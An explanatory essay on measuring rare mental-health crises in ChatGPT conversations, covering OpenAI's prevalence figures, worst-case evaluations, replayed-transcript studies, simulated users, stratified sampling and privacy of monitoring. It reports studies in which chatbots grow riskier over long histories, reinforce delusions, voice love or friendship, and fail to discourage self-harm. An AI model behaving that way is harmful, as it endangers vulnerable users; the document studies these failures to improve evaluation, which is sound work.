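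## How OpenAI measures and tests for rare distressed conversations

A company can hire testers to imitate someone who provokes a chatbot, but it has to search real conversations to find out how many of its users are in crisis. Such conversations are so rare that a random sample could easily miss them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates for three kinds of distress.

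### Shares of users and shares of messages

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Emotional reliance here means signs of an attachment to the model that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The suicide figures are not fully comparable, because the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

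Psychosis or mania looks seven times as common among users as among messages. One flagged message is enough for a user to count, however many ordinary messages that person also sends. The two shares are related as follows:

share of messages = share of users × (messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user) × share of affected users' messages that show signs

For psychosis or mania, the last two terms must multiply to about one seventh. If affected users send an average number of messages, about one in seven of their messages shows signs, or one in 70 if they send ten times the average. Both cases fit the published figures, so the figures can't show whether people in crisis are heavy users. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many messages the affected users send and how long their conversations are.

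The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the rates into numbers of people. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) uses 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people expressing suicidal plans or intent each week. A yearly total can't be calculated from a weekly count alone. For the 1.2 million figure, it could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

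Company logs can include people whom clinics miss. NPR describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months. The conversation fills nearly 1,800 pages. According to her mother, her human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

The estimates depend heavily on the detector. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, as doctors do when they test for a rare disease. It doesn't give its false-alarm rate, but even a low one could greatly inflate the estimates. If a detector found every real case of psychosis or mania but also wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, the false alarms would make up 0.05% of users, and a reported rate of 0.07% would mean a true rate of only 0.02%.

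Companies' figures are also hard to compare because their units differ. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in a given week, while the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues report for severe potential for distorted beliefs is a share of Claude conversations. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) calls the two rates comparable, but if every ChatGPT user had ten conversations that week and each affected user showed signs in one of them, 0.07% of users would be 0.007% of conversations.

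### Tests built from difficult cases

Comparing two models on live traffic is slow because bad replies to people in distress are rare. OpenAI's early trials of GPT-5.1 on real users gave estimates with wide error bars for this reason, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The company therefore also tests models before release on conversations close to a worst case, which are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models.

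OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the tests around cases its models were still getting wrong, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Language models grade the replies. On the mental health test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable reply 27.3% of the time and the October version 92.6%. On the emotional reliance test, the rate rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

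Testing on prompts that one model failed can make the next model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally good, and each consistently fails on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. If a company tests both only on the prompts that the first model fails, the first will score 0% and the second 100%. This effect may explain some of the rise from 27.3% to 92.6%. Better evidence of improvement is OpenAI's estimate that, in real traffic, replies falling short of its rules became 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations.

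The tests have also changed, as OpenAI had warned they might. The same August model that scored 50.7% on emotional reliance scores 68.8% in the GPT-5.1 document, two weeks later, so it is unsafe to compare scores from different documents.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o:

- Mental health: 39% fewer undesired replies (677 replies)
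- Suicide and self-harm: 52% fewer (630 replies)
- Emotional reliance: 42% fewer (507 replies)

These are relative reductions without a starting rate, so a fall of 39% could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of replies, which OpenAI calls fair. Two raters who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, and this rises to 68% if each approved 80% at random. Agreement of 71% is therefore barely better than chance if most replies were acceptable.

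OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from real-world scenarios that it expected models to fail. It estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" as these conversations grew longer. OpenAI had said in August that its safeguards could degrade in long exchanges, and this was its first published answer to that problem. But it doesn't explain in the text whether 95% is a share of replies or of whole conversations. A conversation with 50 risky replies has a 95% chance of containing no failure if the figure is a share of conversations, but only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) if it is a share of replies and failures are independent.

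Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a later figure that is clearly measured per reply. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its rules in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a 99% rate would still leave a 39% chance of at least one failure in 50 replies. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that chance.

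### Warning signs spread over time

A request that looks harmless on its own can be dangerous given what the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes meant to address this. The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, and it introduced "safety summaries" to carry those signs into later conversations.

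A safety summary is a short factual note about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it. OpenAI keeps the summary for a limited time, uses it only when a serious safety concern arises, and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's general memory. Safety summaries suit people who write across hundreds of short threads better than a limit on thread length does.

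OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. A relative improvement of 50% could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60% of test cases, or from 60% to 90%. The model would still fail in 40% of cases in the first example and 10% in the second.

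In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could affect someone's later conversations, for example if a summary attributes a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who wrote them. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, but an average over those chats would barely change if such errors affected only a few novelists.

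The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't yet cover delusions or emotional reliance, although the logs of delusional users show beliefs and attachments developing over many threads.

### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its prevalence estimates, because they depend on private conversations and an unpublished detector. The internal safety tests are also hard to judge. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, complains that OpenAI provides "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the names of broad categories.

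Outsiders can test ChatGPT by opening their own accounts, but new accounts have no history. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts. It found that the system often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A short test with new accounts may therefore make the system look better or worse than it is for long-term users.

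OpenAI reported at the same time that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. The figures don't show whether the heaviest users were studying, role-playing or in distress.

*Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Other researchers can run it on any model and dispute the grading. But the test measures how models reply to given conversations, so it can't show how many real users have such conversations.

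### The same user after a longer history

Researchers can remove self-selection from a test of the model by sending it the same message twice, once in a new conversation and once at the end of a long one, and comparing the replies.

Nicholls and colleagues tested five models this way. A researcher had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe he lives in a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT. The team then gave each model the same 12 test messages with none of this conversation as context, with its first 50 turns, and with all 116. In one message, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written them.

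GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Its protective behavior, such as questioning Lee's beliefs or suggesting outside help, also declined. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew. They could use the earlier messages as evidence that Lee was unwell, which a single message might not reveal. Grok 4.1 Fast was already the riskiest model with no history, so a test that measured only deterioration would have understated its danger.

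The team generated only one reply for each combination of model, message and history, although extra replies in two cases were largely consistent. The history also became more delusional as it grew longer, and by the end the chatbot in the transcript had a name and claimed to be conscious. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of delusional content. To isolate length, the team could have added 116 turns about an unrelated topic such as cooking before the same messages.

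*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the words of real people instead. The researchers took short excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and asked newer models to reply to each user message. They left the models' replies out of the conversation, so each new message followed the original transcript. They then added as many as 400 earlier messages from before the excerpt.

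With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to suicidal users, compared with 30.0% without them. Every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of expressions of love or friendship by about six. These estimates adjust for how often earlier chatbot replies had shown the same behaviour. The effects on flattery and actively helping with harm were indistinguishable from zero.

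The comparison of 30.0% with 41.1% still involves some selection, because the researchers left excerpts with fewer than 350 earlier messages out of the longer condition but kept them in the baseline. If people write harder messages late in long conversations, the failure rate would rise even if the history had no effect. The researchers also plotted results for a constant set of excerpts, which avoids this problem, but they did so for delusional replies and discouraging violence, not for self-harm. The self-harm excerpts came from only six people.

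Replaying a transcript also changes what the test measures. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the excerpts, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which had also used GPT-4o. They expected a gap because they had chosen excerpts with harmful replies, but the rerun also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions. A safer model has the opposite problem because it receives a history full of another model's bad replies, which it might never have written itself, so the test mostly measures whether it can recover from them.

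In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 daily messages from a fictional man developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat his experiences as a possible illness on day 3, while four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem consistently from day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. His messages became more alarming as the conversation grew longer, so either could explain later changes in the models' replies. Sending the day-30 message in a new conversation would help separate the two effects.

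### How simulated users differ from real ones

In a test with a fixed script, the user's messages stay the same whether the chatbot's replies would have calmed the person or made things worse, so these tests can't measure how a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. Many researchers therefore have another language model play the user. The simulated user can respond to each reply, but the results then depend on how well a model can imitate someone who is depressed, dependent or delusional.

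*The Average Patient* (2026) compared real people's answers to psychiatric questionnaires with those of patients simulated by 17 models. Two real people with the same total score differed from each other 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients did. On a nine-question depression scale, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10 to 15% of the questions, because one person sleeps badly while another can't concentrate. The simulated patients gave that answer at most 4.5% of the time.

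The researchers trace this partly to how little a typical instruction specifies. If it names one of four levels of severity, it carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

of information, so any other differences between simulated patients must come from randomness in the answers, and the models' answers are highly concentrated. Giving the models real people's symptom profiles restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. This matters for long conversations because the people who have them are unusual to begin with, and a simulation built around the typical patient is likely to leave them out.

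Simulated patients also recover too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured how long depressed patients stayed in a "problem" stage, repeating the same story with little reflection. Simulated patients mostly left this stage by about the third turn, whereas more than 40% of the human patients were still in it throughout the first 16 turns. People who remain stuck have more reason to keep talking. However, some of the human conversations were acted, so the comparison is only partly with real patients.

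Errors in simulating users can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people who asked AI agents to carry out tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, which raised the agents' success rates. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a simulated delusional user with instructions never to correct or push back on what the chatbot says about itself. Allan Brooks, by contrast, says he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. A simulated user who never expresses doubt gives the chatbot fewer chances to correct a delusion or to dismiss the doubts a real person might raise.

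### Sampling long conversations on purpose

Real conversations avoid these problems if researchers can find enough of the right ones. In the invented population of a million conversations, 1% were long and 10% of those involved a crisis, so 1,000 random draws found one crisis on average. Drawing 500 from the long conversations and 500 from the rest would find about 50:

| | Long conversations | The rest |
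|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the population | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Draws | 500 | 500 |
| Expected crises found | 50 | 0 |
| Conversations each draw represents | 20 | 1,980 |

The raw crisis rate in this sample is 5% (50 out of 1,000), which is 50 times too high. To recover the true rate, researchers weight each group by its share of the population:

1% × 10% + 99% × 0% = 0.1%

This method, called stratified sampling, is also far more precise here than simple random sampling. With 1,000 conversations drawn at random, the standard error, or typical chance error, is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate being measured. With the stratified sample, it is about 0.013 points. A simple random sample would need about 55,000 conversations to match that precision.

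Reporting the two groups separately avoids the common mistake of combining them without weighting, which produces rates that represent neither population. *RealCompanion* samples some messages in proportion to ordinary traffic and others because they seemed likely to need the chatbot's memory, and it calculates rates for ordinary traffic only from the first group.

The design works so well in the example because short conversations contain no crises. If one in 1,000 of them did, the true overall rate would be about 0.2%, but a sample of 500 short conversations would have a 61% chance of including no crises, and the estimate would stay near 0.1%. If the sample included exactly one, it would represent 1,980 conversations and push the estimate to about 0.3%. This is a serious weakness because half the conversations in the delusion logs had 14 messages or fewer.

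One solution is to sample conversations by more than their length. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system that uses an automatic risk score to set each item's chance of being sampled. The score is not used to judge whether the item breaks the rules, and weighting keeps the overall estimate unbiased. Because risk scores can be wrong, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines them with fixed groups. A chatbot company could sample extra conversations that are long, take place late at night or receive a high distress score, while still sampling plenty of others.

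Researchers can apply the same method to people. If the 100,000 users in the invented population have ten conversations each, 10,000 have a long one and 1,000 have a crisis. Researchers who sampled 500 people with a long conversation and 500 without one would again find about 50 in crisis, but the weighted rate would be 1% of people (10% × 10%). Grouping people by total messages as well would include Ben, who spends hours a day on short chats. Sampling people also lets researchers see when a problem began and whether it spread across many threads.

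### Privacy and ordinary heavy users

A single transcript may mention someone's divorce, but linking a year of their conversations may also reveal their employer, medication and doubts about their children. Phang and colleagues linked the accounts of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users without anyone reading the conversations, but someone still has to check the labels an automatic system assigns.

Sampling long conversations on purpose puts more of this burden on the people who have them. In the example, a long conversation is 99 times as likely as a short one to enter the sample, and 450 of the 500 long conversations contain no crisis. Most of those people are programmers, students or novelists who have done nothing to invite extra scrutiny. For a statistical estimate, this seems acceptable if the company removes names, limits who can read the text and doesn't act against anyone in the sample.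 The estimate needs only a few hundred conversations, and the company can sort them by length without reading them. But reviewers might come across someone in immediate danger, so the company would have to decide in advance when to make an exception and offer help.

Continuous monitoring is much harder to justify, because it covers everyone and a flag can have consequences. Suppose a detector catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations. Among the 10,000 long conversations, it would flag 900 correctly and 450 wrongly, so a third of its flags would be false. Among all one million conversations, it would wrongly flag about 50,000, and 98% of its flags would be false. Restricting the detector to long conversations makes each flag more reliable, but ordinary heavy users would receive all the false ones. Someone who had one long conversation a week would have a 93% chance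 of at least one false flag in a year, if the errors were independent.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff with limited access review flagged conversations, along with the surrounding messages and patterns over time. They can ban accounts, and they notify the police of imminent threats to others. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

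For self-harm, OpenAI later added an option that gives users more choice. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, adults can name someone for the company to contact if the user seems at serious risk. Staff review each case first, and the contact receives no transcript. In a false alarm, a stranger still reads the conversation and a friend gets a frightening message. The option also can't help people who have nobody to name, who may include some of the loneliest heavy users.

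Reminders to take a break inconvenience ordinary users much less. OpenAI says that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a group that received no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random sample of users, and report the result separately for those with the longest conversations.
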